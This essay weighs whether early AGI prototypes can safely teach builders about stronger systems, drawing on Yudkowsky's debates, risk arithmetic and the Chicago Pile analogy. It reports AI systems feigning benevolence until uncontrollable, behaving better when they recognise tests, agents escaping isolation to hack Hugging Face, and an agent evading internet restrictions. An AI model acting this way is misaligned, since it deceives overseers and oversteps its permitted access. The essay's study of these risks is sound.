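Yudkowsky's main example of a system that behaves well only while it is weak comes from a proposal Hibbard made in 2001. Hibbard suggested that simple machines first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness would serve as their reward.

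Yudkowsky objected that a machine could learn the wrong thing without anyone noticing. He told a well-known story, which he warned might be untrue, about a program the US Army wanted to use to spot camouflaged tanks. It sorted the researchers' photographs perfectly, including ones not used in its training, but did no better than chance when the Pentagon tried it. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the program had learned to recognise the weather.

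A machine that values smiling faces might make a similar mistake. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by doing what people ask. Once it is powerful enough, it might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces because they satisfy it just as well.

Hibbard replied that the tank story did not apply to reinforcement learning in general, in which a system learns from rewards. In his design, people's expressions of agreement would keep teaching the machine what happiness was. Yudkowsky answered that a young machine cannot fill the galaxy with tiny faces, so people never get a chance to frown at it for doing so. By the time it can, the faces will vastly outnumber people's frowns.

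The machine in this example deceives nobody. Its goal stays the same throughout, and only its opportunities change. Once somebody has thought of the problem, they can easily test for it by showing the machine a smiley-face badge and checking whether it responds as it would to a happy person. But thinking of the problem is hard, and a weak machine may do nothing that suggests it.

Yudkowsky and colleagues raised the more troublesome possibility of an AI that pretends to be benevolent until people can no longer destroy it. Such a machine would be much harder to test for a particular fault, since it would try to give the right answer.

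People learn more from bad behaviour than from good behaviour. If a new babysitter steals from a purse on her first evening, the parents learn that she is dishonest. If she takes nothing, she may be honest, or she may not yet have found anything worth stealing. Similarly, early AGI systems could more easily show that a design is bad than that it is good. This is still useful to the builders, since finding out what doesn't work is a large part of experimental science.

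### The dilemma

Together the premises put the builders in a dilemma. If a prototype is safe because it is weak, its good behaviour is little evidence of how a strong one would behave. But running a prototype strong enough to be informative may itself be the disaster that the experiment was supposed to prevent.

In a series of increasingly capable systems, let *L* be the level of capability at which people can begin to learn what they need to know from a system, and *D* the level at which they can no longer correct it. The builders need *L* to be below *D* by enough to leave them room to stop. The dilemma is inescapable only if *L* is at or above *D*. The Institute's premise is that it may be, and nobody on either side had measured either level.

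There are also several lessons to learn, each with its own *L*. The OpenCog characters of 2012 could already show how an agent copes with competing needs, and they posed no danger. A childlike system might show which moral lessons an AI tends to misunderstand. To find out whether an AI hides its intentions from its teachers, people would need one clever enough to know that it has teachers and that they can be fooled. To see what an AI does when it could overpower everyone, people would have to let it reach that position.

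The dilemma is very strong for that last lesson and fairly weak for the others. Yudkowsky and colleagues accepted this when they predicted that it would become easier to learn how to reduce the risks as advanced AI came nearer, which would hardly be true if every informative system were already beyond control. Builders must therefore use lessons they can learn safely to predict what an overwhelmingly powerful AI would do. This requires both experiments and a theory that connects their results to the behavior of the more powerful AI.

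### Fifty experiments

Even a small risk adds up if people take it often enough. Suppose, for illustration, that each experiment with a system close to AGI has a 1 percent chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe, and that the experiments are independent. The chance of getting through fifty experiments safely is 0.99^50, or about 60.5 percent, so the chance of a catastrophe is about 39.5 percent.

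Individual teams might never see that figure. If ten teams ran five experiments each, every team would take a risk of about 4.9 percent and might reasonably think it was being careful.

Yudkowsky wrote similarly in Bostrom and Cirkovic that anyone who keeps dealing cards from a deck will eventually deal the ace of clubs. He was describing a world in which one AI could destroy humanity and no AI could stop researchers from building more. He thought such a world was unlikely, but that people would be doomed if they lived in it.

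The builders would reject the assumption that the risk stays the same, because they experiment to learn. If the first experiment carries a 1 percent risk and each one teaches them enough to cut the risk of the next by a tenth, the total risk over fifty experiments is about 9.5 percent, and it stays below 10 percent however long they continue. But success also leads people to build more capable systems. If the risk instead grows by a twentieth with each experiment, it reaches about 11 percent by the fiftieth, and the total is about 88 percent.

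They could also deny that the experiments are independent. Perhaps the 1 percent is the chance that all systems of this kind are lethal, and otherwise none are. In that case, fifty experiments are no riskier than one, because the first would show which is true. This would be a good argument if all fifty systems were much alike. It is weaker if each is more capable than the last, because surviving one system tells us little about whether we would survive a much more capable one.

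A system that rewrites itself raises the same problem within a single experiment. Yudkowsky and colleagues pointed out that such an AI might have to make a million changes to its code in sequence without any of them being catastrophic. To keep the total risk below 1 percent, the average risk from each change would have to be about one in a hundred million. Nobody could establish a risk that low by testing, which helps explain why the Institute wanted proofs. But most programming mistakes just make a program stop working, so relatively few of those changes might be able to do serious harm.

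### A useful middle range

The builders' best answer to the dilemma is that risk probably rises gradually with capability. Between a video game character and a superintelligence, there may be systems that can learn a trade, lie and pursue a plan for a week, but cannot outwit an alert team of engineers. If so, people should spend as long as they can studying these systems.

In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, Yudkowsky considers what would follow if the builders were right that the first AGI cannot do catastrophic damage by itself and that a majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from a few bad ones. Researchers could then copy each other's successes, and governments could require them to report how they keep their systems safe and penalise those whose systems cause harm. Yudkowsky was willing to switch to this approach if intelligence did not jump sharply. Goertzel wanted something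 similar, so much of their disagreement is about whether such a jump would happen, which neither of them knew.

Yudkowsky thought people should prepare for a sharp jump in intelligence anyway, because an AI designed to stay Friendly through a sudden rise should also stay Friendly through a slow one. This is sensible if there is time to do the harder design work. But if that work takes thirty years and somebody else builds an AGI in fifteen, people may not have a safe design for either a sudden or a slow rise when they need one.

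Another answer to the builders is that a gradual cause can have a sudden effect. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, points out that human and chimpanzee brains look very similar, although only humans build cities. A little more of the same ingredients apparently made an enormous difference. If AI behaves like this, people could be in the middle range without knowing how close they were to the top of it.

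The length of the middle range also matters. One commenter on *The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 summary of its case, thought an AI takeover would be about three times less likely if people had three years to work with nearly human AGIs before any of them became obviously superintelligent. No calculation supports this estimate, but it suggests how much the extra time could matter. For someone who started at 90 percent, the risk would fall to 30 percent, a huge improvement but still a terrible risk. The reduction would also depend on people using the time to make AI safer, and not mainly to make it more capable.

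### Toy models and sealed rooms

One reader of the dialogue between Muehlhauser and Wang thought the Institute should take seriously Wang's point that a Friendly AI might need some practical testing before launch. The reader suggested that people could build toy models instead of a whole AGI, keep them under control, and learn how parts of the design behave.

One part of Goertzel's GOLEM, the Tester, could be tried without building an AGI. The Tester checks predictions against past events, so somebody could run it on forty years of weather records with no risk of a takeover. Before anyone relied on the Tester in an AGI, the experiment could show whether it can tell a good forecaster from a lucky one.

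Another reader replied that a test of a self-improving AI can turn into a deployment without anybody intending it. Testing the parts separately may help, but people would have to know that none of the parts could improve itself and that parts which work alone will also work together. Otherwise every part might pass its test, and the finished system might use its abilities to escape the test environment.

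Several readers then argued about whether a test environment could hold such a system. One said that these environments exist to prevent damage to the outside world, and that people able to engineer an advanced intelligence should be able to engineer its restraints. Another suggested a computer with no outside connections and a rule against communicating with the program while it runs.

The reader who had worried about accidental deployment expected people to get careless. After a thousand failed experiments, the precautions would feel unnecessary, and somebody would turn off the firewall to look at Facebook. He also imagined monkeys who keep a man in a cave to make toys for them. They threaten him whenever he goes near the entrance, but ignore him when he sits quietly at the back, building a machine gun from the spare parts they brought him.

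The monkey example illustrates the danger of confining something much cleverer than its guards, so it has little bearing on toy models. The Facebook story is more worrying because it doesn't require the AI to do anything unusual. People soon bypass inconvenient safeguards, as office workers do when they prop open a fire door.

Another proposal in the same discussion was to limit how long a program runs. Under this proposal, if an analysis of the program's code showed that it would need at least 35 minutes on a certain computer to become more capable than a human, it should be safe to run it for half an hour. The worried reader would have stopped it after a minute at most, because learning comes in jumps and nobody knew in advance how many such programs would be a "Michelangelo" of self-improvement. He also thought that people did not yet understand self-improvement well enough to measure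 it, and that nobody should look for its dangers by running programs that might trigger them.

The reader who had proposed the time limit agreed that the theory had to come first. He hoped it might show that people could safely build systems at the level of a chimpanzee or a dog, and then use them to test further theories. This is a reasonable compromise, since prototypes would have an important role but people would need some theory to decide which ones to build.

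### If somebody else will build it anyway

Even if the Institute's premises are all correct and a careful group decides to wait, other groups may not. Some readers of the Muehlhauser and Wang dialogue asked who could stop progress worldwide by defunding AGI research. One warned Muehlhauser's side that if they slowed such research, somebody else would probably succeed first, and their safety work might then be of little use.

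Yudkowsky largely agreed that others would build AGI. In Bostrom and Cirkovic, he called strategies that need everyone's cooperation unworkable, and he thought that halting a technology usually required such a strategy. He also expected the problem to get worse over time, as better computers made it easier to build an AI by brute force, with less understanding. He concluded that somebody had to get Friendly AI right "on the first try", before anyone else built an AGI to a lower standard. By 2025 he was advocating a worldwide halt, a strategy of the kind he had dismissed.

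A race complicates the case for waiting for a complete theory. The reader who proposed toy models imagined that Goertzel is a month away from launching an AGI that is 80 percent Friendly. Yudkowsky has a 95 percent Friendly design ready, which he could improve to 97 percent in one month and 100 percent in two. The reader asked whether Yudkowsky should launch it now.

The reader did not say what the percentages meant. If they are the chances of a good outcome, and only the first launch matters, Yudkowsky has a 95 percent chance if he launches now. If he waits two months, the chance is 100 percent if Goertzel holds off and 80 percent if Goertzel goes ahead. If *q* is the probability that Goertzel goes ahead, waiting gives an average chance of 100 − 20*q* percent, which is better than 95 percent only if *q* is below a quarter. Yudkowsky could therefore think Goertzel's project reckless and still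 have good reason to launch an imperfect AGI of his own.

This example is about finished AGIs, and it applies less well to the early systems that the builders wanted to study. A harmless prototype does not stop anybody else from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky made this point about AIs that choose never to grow beyond a fixed level, writing that they "cancel out of the equation" unless they are strong enough to defeat or prevent the others. An artificial toddler would be in the same position and could help only through what people learned from it.

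That knowledge could be valuable, especially if it persuaded other teams to be careful, but they could also use it to go faster. OpenCog published its code, so a careless competitor could have used the engineering lessons and ignored the ethical ones. The fact that others will build is therefore a good reason to hurry with all kinds of safety research, but it favours prototypes only if they improve safety more than they speed up development.

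### Bird flu and tobacco plants

Wang had told Muehlhauser that safety would come only from "more research on all related topics". Muehlhauser asked whether this was true of every subject, and gave the example of Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist who had recently altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. He asked whether people should vigorously pursue research to make the virus deadlier still, because more research always leads to more safety. He added that he was not broadly comparing AGI with supervirus research, and only wanted to know why Wang rejected his advice to slow one kind of research and speed up another (Muehlhauser and Wang).

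The question was fair. If Wang thought that some virus experiments were too dangerous, he could not defend AGI experiments merely by saying that research improves safety. He would have to explain how AGI experiments were different. His reply that nobody had the evidence to ask others to slow down may be the start of an explanation, but he did not develop it.

One reader of the dialogue argued that scientists already know a great deal about flu, including which experiments are dangerous, but that AGI research was nowhere near that stage. The reader offered a better analogy, comparing Muehlhauser to somebody shouting at Dmitri Ivanovsky in 1892 to stop studying viruses until he knew it was safe.

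The Russian botanist Ivanovsky found that sap from diseased tobacco plants was still infectious after passing through a filter fine enough to catch bacteria. If he had stopped his research, people would have taken longer to understand polio and smallpox, and nobody would have been safer. The comparison works well for the AGI software of 2012, which also posed little danger.

The comparison with early virology works less well for the systems that the builders hoped to make next. Ivanovsky studied a disease that already existed, whereas the builders wanted to create the thing they would study. He also could not have started a pandemic. Virologists gained that sort of power only after many decades, during which they also learned to handle viruses safely. The argument about Fouchier's ferret experiments came 120 years after Ivanovsky's filter, while Goertzel hoped to go from half-finished code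 to an AGI toddler in about five years.

The reader's argument has another problem. If flu researchers can tell which of their experiments are dangerous and AGI researchers cannot, the AGI researchers have more reason to be careful. Their ignorance makes it unfair to accuse them of knowingly doing something deadly, but it does not make the experiment safer.

### One shot

Yudkowsky and Soares put the argument in a new form in 2025. They divide history into "Before", when AIs cannot yet take over the world, and "After", when they can. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, another online supplement to their book, accepts that people can do some testing and observation Before. But it argues that the case that matters will differ somewhat from the cases they tested, and that they will get only one attempt at it.

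One of its examples is a plan to have several superintelligences police each other. People could try this with weaker AIs, and the trial might go well, but the weaker AIs would never have had the option of joining forces against everybody. People could also trick a weak AI into thinking it had a chance to seize power, and train it to turn the chance down. They would then have to hope that the training would still work on a much cleverer AI with a real opportunity.

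The discussion under *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, an online post about the book, explains more fully why this hope might fail. An AI's mind will probably change a great deal as it becomes superintelligent, and any successor it designs may work differently inside. So people who study a mind Before need a theory of how minds change to apply what they learn to a mind After, and they cannot have tested that theory on the change from Before to After. Scientists and programmers know from experience that such theories often fail when they are first applied in new conditions.

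This argument improves on the 2008 version because it does not depend on a hard takeoff. Even if AI progresses slowly for thirty years, there will be a first time when an AI could really succeed in taking over. It is also closer to the builders' position, since it includes the claim that people can learn a good deal from experiments Before.

A critic in the same discussion agreed that a situation in which mistakes kill you differs from one in which they don't, but thought the two might be alike in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The critic thought an argument as abstract as Yudkowsky and Soares's could not show whether the chance of failure was high or low.

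The critic is right that a difference is not automatically a danger. People learn from experiments even though every experiment differs somehow from the case they care about. But some differences do matter, even in the critic's example. A hair dryer from New York may burn out in Sydney, where the voltage is almost twice as high. An electrician can predict this because she knows that voltage affects a hair dryer and the hemisphere doesn't. To make similar predictions about an AI, people would need to know which differences affect its behavior.

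One difference that probably matters is whether the AI could win a fight against people. Experiments might show whether its good behaviour depends on expecting to lose, for instance by varying how likely it thinks it is to win and checking whether its behaviour changes. The results would be more convincing if people could also read the AI's reasoning, and less convincing if it could tell that the opportunities to win were fake.

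Another participant thought the critic put the chance of a substantially different environment below 50 or 60 percent, and did not understand why the estimate was so low. Even 40 percent would be uncomfortable, though a changed environment would not necessarily lead to a catastrophe. This disagreement is about the size of a risk, a narrower question than the old one of whether experiments can teach anything.

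### Tests and incidents in 2025 and 2026

By the mid-2020s, AI systems could write software and work for hours without help, so people could check some of these premises against their behaviour. None of the systems below has undergone anything like a hard takeoff.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported that models sometimes recognised when they were being tested and were less likely to misbehave covertly when they did. This supports the premise that good behaviour in a weak system does not show what a strong one will do, since some of the good behaviour depended on the test. It does not show that the models were planning to misbehave later, because they may just have been more careful when tested, as a learner driver is with an examiner in the car. Yudkowsky and colleagues had predicted in 2010, without any prototype, that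 an AI might behave better while people could still punish it. But it took experiments on working models to find out that recognising a test could change their behaviour, and by how much.

The next case supports the premise that an informative system may escape correction. From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not realise until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, so the attack did not require anyone to give them a hostile goal.

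The incident is also evidence against treating every escape as final. OpenAI contained the agents, outside investigators studied what they had done, and people learned things about groups of agents that they might not have learned from theory alone. The incident seems to fall in the middle range that the builders hoped for. But OpenAI took a week to notice, which is alarming because a more capable system might have done much more in that time.

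On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, according to Reuters, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. This supports none of the four premises directly, but it is some evidence for the builders' side, because OpenAI built a system, found a fault and changed its plans while it still could. The failure was also more informative than a pass would have been, since OpenAI would then have had to ask whether the model had recognised the tests.

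Shelving a release keeps a model away from the public, but the model might still escape from the laboratory. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around the restrictions on its internet access during training, and the company stopped that training run. According to the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India, OpenAI then paused other training of its most capable models, along with any testing or use that gave them access to tools. It said it would resume training once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

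## The comparison with nuclear engineering

The physicists who built the first nuclear reactor also had to decide how far they could take an experiment, and they had worked out most of the answer before they started. Yudkowsky used their story as the main historical comparison in his 2008 chapter to explain how an AI could improve slowly for years and then very fast. But the story also supports the case for building prototypes, because the physicists found a dangerous threshold by studying prototypes that could not cross it.

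### Fermi's pile

In his chapter in the volume edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, Yudkowsky began with Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day. In 1933 Rutherford dismissed the hope of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Nine years later, Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago built a pile of graphite and uranium and started the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction.

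When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons. Some escape, some are absorbed by other materials, and some split further nuclei, which release more neutrons. Physicists write *k* for the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. Each generation of neutrons is therefore *k* times as large as the last. After fifty generations, a thousand neutrons become about five if *k* is 0.9 and about 117,000 if *k* is 1.1.

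Fermi calculated that *k* would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of the pile. His team finished layer 57 on the night of 1 December 1942, with neutron-absorbing cadmium rods inserted to prevent a self-sustaining reaction. The next day they drew out the last rod a little at a time. Before the final pull, Fermi announced that this time the reading would climb without levelling off, and it did. With *k* at 1.0006, the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing about 16,000-fold over 14 doublings. The Nuclear Museum gives the pile's output as only half a watt.

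Yudkowsky drew two lessons from this. The first was that slow research can produce a fast machine. The physicists took years to build the pile, but its reactions happened at the speed of neutrons, and transistors are also much faster than people. The second was that a steady cause can have a sudden effect. The team added layers at an even pace, and the last one turned a reaction that faded into one that grew. Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI might cross a similar threshold if the average number of further improvements triggered by each improvement rose from 0.9994 to 1.0006.

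The lesson about speed is sound. Rutherford's mistake in 1933 is harder to learn from, because physicists didn't discover that uranium nuclei could split in two until the end of 1938. He was probably right about the reactions he knew, but wrong to assume there were no others worth knowing. This is a good reason to distrust an expert who says that AGI will never come, but experts have also dismissed many things that never happened.

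### Why the pile rose slowly

At a *k* of 1.0006, each generation of neutrons is 0.06 percent larger than the last, so their number doubles in about 1,155 generations. In Yudkowsky's figures, a hundred fissions release 242 neutrons within about a ten-thousandth of a second and another 1.58 an average of ten seconds later, when the fragments of the split nuclei decay. If all of them came as quickly as the first 242, the reaction would double in about 0.12 seconds. Yudkowsky estimated that the late neutrons raise the average generation time to about a tenth of a second, which gives a doubling time of about two minutes. His estimate is rough, since his own figures give an average of 0.065 seconds and a doubling time of about 75 seconds. Either way, the late neutrons slow the reaction at least several hundred times.

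They can do this despite being only 0.65 percent of the total. When *k* is 1.0006, the prompt neutrons alone would make each generation about 0.994 times the size of the last, so the reaction would die out without the late neutrons. Because it depends on them, their delay slows its growth. Once *k* passes about 1.0065, the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction by themselves, and physicists call the pile "prompt critical". Fermi stopped less than a tenth of the way from *k* = 1 to that point. If his pile had been doubling every 0.12 seconds, the rise that took 28 minutes would have taken less than two seconds, and nobody could have pushed a rod back in time.

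The operators could not leave even the slow reaction unattended. If power doubles every two minutes and nothing slows it down, half a watt becomes more than 500 kilowatts in 40 minutes. Delayed neutrons gave the operators time to act, but they also had to know when to stop the reaction.

This part of the story best supports the Institute's case. Suppose the team had never heard of delayed neutrons and had only watched the pile double every two minutes. They might reasonably have expected that pulling the rod out further would speed up the growth in proportion. That would have been a fair guess for the first tenth of a percent above criticality, but a terrible one near 0.65 percent. They could not have learned from those 28 calm minutes that a second threshold was so close to the first.

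Reactors can be controlled because fission releases some neutrons after a delay. Physicists detected these delayed neutrons in 1939 by bombarding small samples of uranium, so this piece of safety knowledge came from experiments but didn't require a working reactor.

### What the small piles taught

Fermi's team began building their 31st experimental pile on 16 November 1942, according to *Argonne's Nuclear Science and Technology Legacy*, an official history by Argonne National Laboratory. None of the earlier thirty could sustain a reaction. Yudkowsky leaves them out of his account, although they are the closest thing in the story to the early systems Goertzel wanted to build.

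Engineers can measure how close a pile is to sustaining a chain reaction before it can sustain one. If a steady source inside the pile supplies *S* neutrons per generation, then at any moment the pile contains *S* new neutrons, *kS* descended from those supplied one generation earlier, *k*²*S* from those supplied two generations earlier, and so on. When *k* is below 1, the total settles at *S*/(1 − *k*), which is 10 times *S* when *k* is 0.9 and 100 times *S* when *k* is 0.99.

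As long as *k* was below 1, the reading had to level off, and Fermi could work out where. Atomic Archive's *Assembly for the Test* describes how, on the morning of 2 December, he pointed to a spot on the graph each time an assistant moved the rod, and the pen rose to that spot and stopped.

The formula also gives a way to find the threshold without crossing it. Suppose a counter registers 100 counts a minute from a source alone, 200 with 25 layers of uranium and graphite around it, and 500 with 40 layers. The threshold is hard to see from these counts, but dividing 100 by each of the last two gives 0.5 and 0.2. The result has fallen by 0.3 over 15 layers, or 0.02 per layer, so it should reach zero after ten more. A reading of 1,000 at 45 layers, which gives 0.1, would confirm that the pile will become critical at about 50.

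*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's 1945 account of the atomic bomb project, describes a refined version of this method. As the pile grew, the physicists measured its neutron activity, divided the square of the pile's effective radius by that activity, and plotted the result against the number of layers. The pile would become critical at the layer where the curve reached zero. Well before that layer, they put cadmium strips into the pile and took them out once a day, with precautions, to check how close the pile was to critical.

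This is very encouraging for the builders. In the terms of the dilemma about instructive prototypes, people could begin to learn at a level far below the one at which they would lose control. A pile with a *k* of 0.9 cannot run away, but it helped the team find a threshold that nobody had ever crossed.

The Institute can answer that the team learned this only because they knew from theory what to plot. By 1 December 1942, every pile they had built had levelled off. Somebody who knew this record but nothing about *k* would have expected the next pile to do the same. In a November 2008 blog post, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky wrote that students in Chicago would have been in danger if Fermi had assumed that 57 layers would behave much like 56.

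But the theory depended on experiments. Early in 1939, Fermi considered it only a remote possibility that uranium gave off neutrons when it split. Without those neutrons, *k* would be zero. Nobody could calculate whether uranium emitted them, so physicists had to measure. They went back and forth between theory and experiment for almost four years, using quantities of uranium that could not do much harm.

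Physicists at Los Alamos later crossed even the second threshold on purpose. In an experiment nicknamed the "dragon", they dropped a slug of nuclear material through an assembly containing more of it, making the two together prompt critical for about a hundredth of a second. The number of neutrons grew by a factor of up to a trillion before the slug fell out and the reaction stopped. This resembles the proposal that a possibly self-improving program could safely run for half an hour if it needed at least 35 minutes to become dangerous. The dragon was a reasonable experiment because the physicists could calculate how long the slug would take to fall and how fast the neutrons would multiply in the meantime, but nobody had a comparable calculation for the program.

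### Igniting the atmosphere

Sometimes a small-scale experiment cannot settle the question, and people have to rely on calculation. In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, the physicist Frank Wilczek recalls that before the first atomic bomb test at Alamogordo in 1945, Fermi seriously considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it would not.

The worry was that the bomb would heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, and that the energy released would heat the surrounding air enough to fuse more, and so on around the world. The reaction would spread only if the hot air gained energy from fusion faster than it lost energy by radiation, a threshold much like *k* = 1.

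The calculation is a serious problem for the necessity claim. It gave people crucial safety knowledge about a bomb before anyone had exploded one. They had to learn it beforehand, because a test that went badly would have killed everyone. They also did not need exact values. To show that a fire will die out, it is enough to show that the most energy fusion could supply is less than the least energy radiation would remove.

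Wilczek applied similar reasoning to particle accelerators. He wrote that where the physics is well understood, people can do ordinary safety engineering and at least foresee the scope of the problems, even though bridges still collapse. An accelerator is meant to go beyond what is well understood, and there "safety engineering enters the domain of theoretical physics." He noted that a collision between two protons at CERN's Large Hadron Collider involves less energy than a dried pea gains by falling one centimetre, so a catastrophe would require a hidden instability that could turn a tiny disturbance into a vast one. He did not think this ruled out a catastrophe, because nuclear weapons exploit instabilities that nobody had suspected fifty years before their design.

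Bieger and colleagues tried to set a limit of this kind on a baby AGI by arguing that it could not become a threat without new knowledge, better software or more hardware. This is the right kind of argument, but they could not quantify how much of each would be too much.

### Castle Bravo

In 1954, nine years after the Alamogordo test, American weapons designers badly underestimated the yield of Castle Bravo, an early hydrogen bomb test. The bomb's fuel was a mixture of lithium-6 and lithium-7. The designers expected only the lithium-6 to add much to the explosion, but the lithium-7 also contributed a great deal. In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares put the yield at three times what the designers had expected. The usual figures are 15 megatons against a prediction of five or six. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a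 Japanese fishing boat.

Castle Bravo is a problem for the view that theory makes a test safe. Its designers were experts in a mature science with precise equations, and they still left out an important reaction. An AGI theorist in 2012 had much less to go on. The test also exposed a mistake that nobody had found on paper, and people corrected the theory afterwards. People who favor building prototypes expect tests to work this way.

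The designers could correct the mistake because the damage, though severe, was limited. They could also have found it without setting off a bomb, by firing fast neutrons at a small piece of lithium-7 in a laboratory and seeing what came out. Like the discovery of delayed neutrons, this would have been an experiment on one ingredient of the machine. The example supports testing the parts of an AGI design separately, as one reader of the Muehlhauser and Wang dialogue had suggested. But people would still have to guess which parts to test, and the bomb's designers did not think lithium-7 was worth worrying about.

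The atmospheric calculation and the Castle Bravo prediction probably looked about equally trustworthy beforehand. One difference is that a generous limit could answer the question about the atmosphere, whereas predicting a bomb's yield requires accounting for every reaction that contributes to it. A case made on paper that an AGI is safe would be much stronger if it needed only a generous limit.

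### What would *k* be for an AGI?

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky called his analogy "inexact" because the same process repeats in a nuclear pile, so physicists can calculate its rate, while an AI can't keep applying the same improvement to the same line of code. It has to invent a new improvement each time, and the next may be much harder to find. He suggested setting aside the details and asking what the AI's average multiplication factor was. Five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he still treated this as an open question, which he described in terms of the returns an AI would get from reinvesting its intelligence.

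Even if somebody found such a factor, it would not be enough to show that a hard takeoff was coming, because the speed would also depend on how long each round takes. Suppose an AI makes 100 improvements in its first round, and each triggers an average of *k* more in the next. After 100 rounds, it is making about 94 improvements per round if *k* is 0.9994 and about 106 if *k* is 1.0006, a difference people might not notice. After 10,000 rounds, it has practically stopped at the lower value and is making about 40,000 per round at the higher one. Those 10,000 rounds would take less than three hours at one second each, but 192 years if each took a week because new versions needed training and testing. A larger factor would make up for slow rounds, since at *k* = 2 even weekly rounds would multiply the improvements per round a thousandfold in ten weeks.

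Delayed neutrons may be more instructive here than the threshold Yudkowsky emphasised. An AI could make some improvements quickly, such as rewriting a piece of code, while others would have to wait for new chips or months of training. The process would have to wait for the slow improvements only if the quick ones could not keep it going by themselves. In that case, people would have time to react even though *k* was above 1. Anyone studying early systems would therefore want to know how much improvement a system can sustain without the slow steps, as well as in total. They might learn something about this from systems still well below the threshold.

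Nobody had made such a measurement when the parties were arguing, so they could draw opposite conclusions from the same analogy. Yudkowsky assumed that intelligence might jump sharply, partly because he considered this the cautious assumption. *Why AI may not foom*, an online post from 2013, suggested that if a hard takeoff might be impossible, it could be best to assume it was impossible and concentrate on making a slow takeoff safe, because the chances of surviving a hard one seemed so poor. A doctor reasons similarly when treating the curable disease a patient may have because the other possible disease has no treatment. This reasoning makes sense if the two kinds of preparation compete for the same money and people, and if preparing for a hard takeoff is hopeless.

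Even a well-defined factor would be harder to measure in an AGI than in a pile, because an AGI might behave differently when tested. Uranium does not react to the neutron counter. If a pile had emitted fewer neutrons during measurements, the physicists' data would still have formed a straight line, but they would have put the threshold in the wrong place. People who test AI systems already have to worry about this, since OpenAI and Apollo Research found in 2025 that AI models sometimes recognised tests and behaved better in them.

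The 57th layer of the Chicago pile was made of the same kind of graphite and uranium as the earlier ones, so the trend in the earlier readings could be extended to it. Yudkowsky's chapter stresses that an AI might rewrite its code from scratch, and a trend measured in one version need not continue in a successor that works differently. A successor might also choose how fast to grow, unlike a pile, which cannot pull out its own control rod. Yudkowsky thought a Friendly AI might keep its growth slow and manageable, while an unfriendly one might rush ahead, which he compared to going prompt critical.

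### The reactor in the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the pile in the tenth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mainly to argue that nobody understands AI well enough to build it safely, and less to argue that AI might take off suddenly. They give more detail in their supplement. General Leslie Groves, who directed the bomb project, had wanted the experiment done outside the city, but the building fell behind schedule. The physicist Arthur Compton avoided asking the university's president for permission because the president would have had to refuse. High-school dropouts waiting to be drafted stacked the bricks. James Conant, a senior science official, is said to have turned white when he found out.

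Yudkowsky and Soares say the pile was safe because Fermi understood it, and that inspectors and rulebooks would have added little. OSTI, the US Department of Energy's office for scientific information, confirms that the pile had no radiation shielding or cooling system, and that Fermi had convinced Compton that his calculations ruled out a runaway reaction. But although Fermi understood the pile very well, he also had an emergency rod that would drop automatically if a detector registered too much radiation, in case he was wrong. The rod crashed down that morning before the pile was critical, an event Yudkowsky had described in 2008.

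Yudkowsky and Soares accept that Fermi's reactor experiment in Chicago could have gone wrong. An unknown effect that appeared only at higher intensities, like the surprise in the Castle Bravo bomb test, could have left the city with an exclusion zone. They still don't condemn the experiment, because it could not have wiped out humanity and the physicists feared that Germany would build a bomb first. The builders reason similarly about early AGI systems, so the two sides mainly disagree about how much damage such a system could do.

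They also exaggerate the danger when they write that a reactor explodes if its multiplication factor goes 0.65 percent past critical. At that point, prompt neutrons alone can sustain the chain reaction, which can destroy a reactor. But the Los Alamos physicists went past it in the Dragon experiment without destroying their laboratory. The damage also depends on how far past that point the reaction goes and for how long.

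The supplement then imagines Chicago without Fermi, where a man named Salviati sees that the bricks suddenly give off more heat when people bring them together. He recognises a process that feeds on itself, and warns that such processes tend to have a point beyond which they explode. His friend Simplicio answers that every process reaches a limit, and that scientists cannot even agree where the danger begins. Salviati replies that the limit may be very high, and that the scientists' disagreement is a reason to worry more. He wants everyone to stop stacking bricks until they have worked out the science.

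Salviati is right that disagreement about a threshold is not reassuring. But his warning came from small heaps of bricks that had already been built without hurting anyone, and it is hard to see how he could work out the science without building more. In the real Chicago, physicists worked it out with thirty small piles. The practical question is therefore which heaps are small enough to build safely, which physicists in 1942 could answer with an equation.

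The most informed objection to the comparison predates the book and came from a reader of *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*. Yudkowsky was then debating the economist Robin Hanson, who thought a sudden takeoff unlikely. The reader pointed out that Fermi had described a precise mechanism, made precise predictions from it and confirmed them by experiment, whereas Yudkowsky had proposed a mechanism for AI without a mathematical or physical model to quantify it. The reader argued that the story of Fermi's pile was therefore evidence only that a takeoff was plausible, which Hanson had already granted to some extent. The reader also criticized Hanson for basing his own forecast on a rough line drawn through several historical events.

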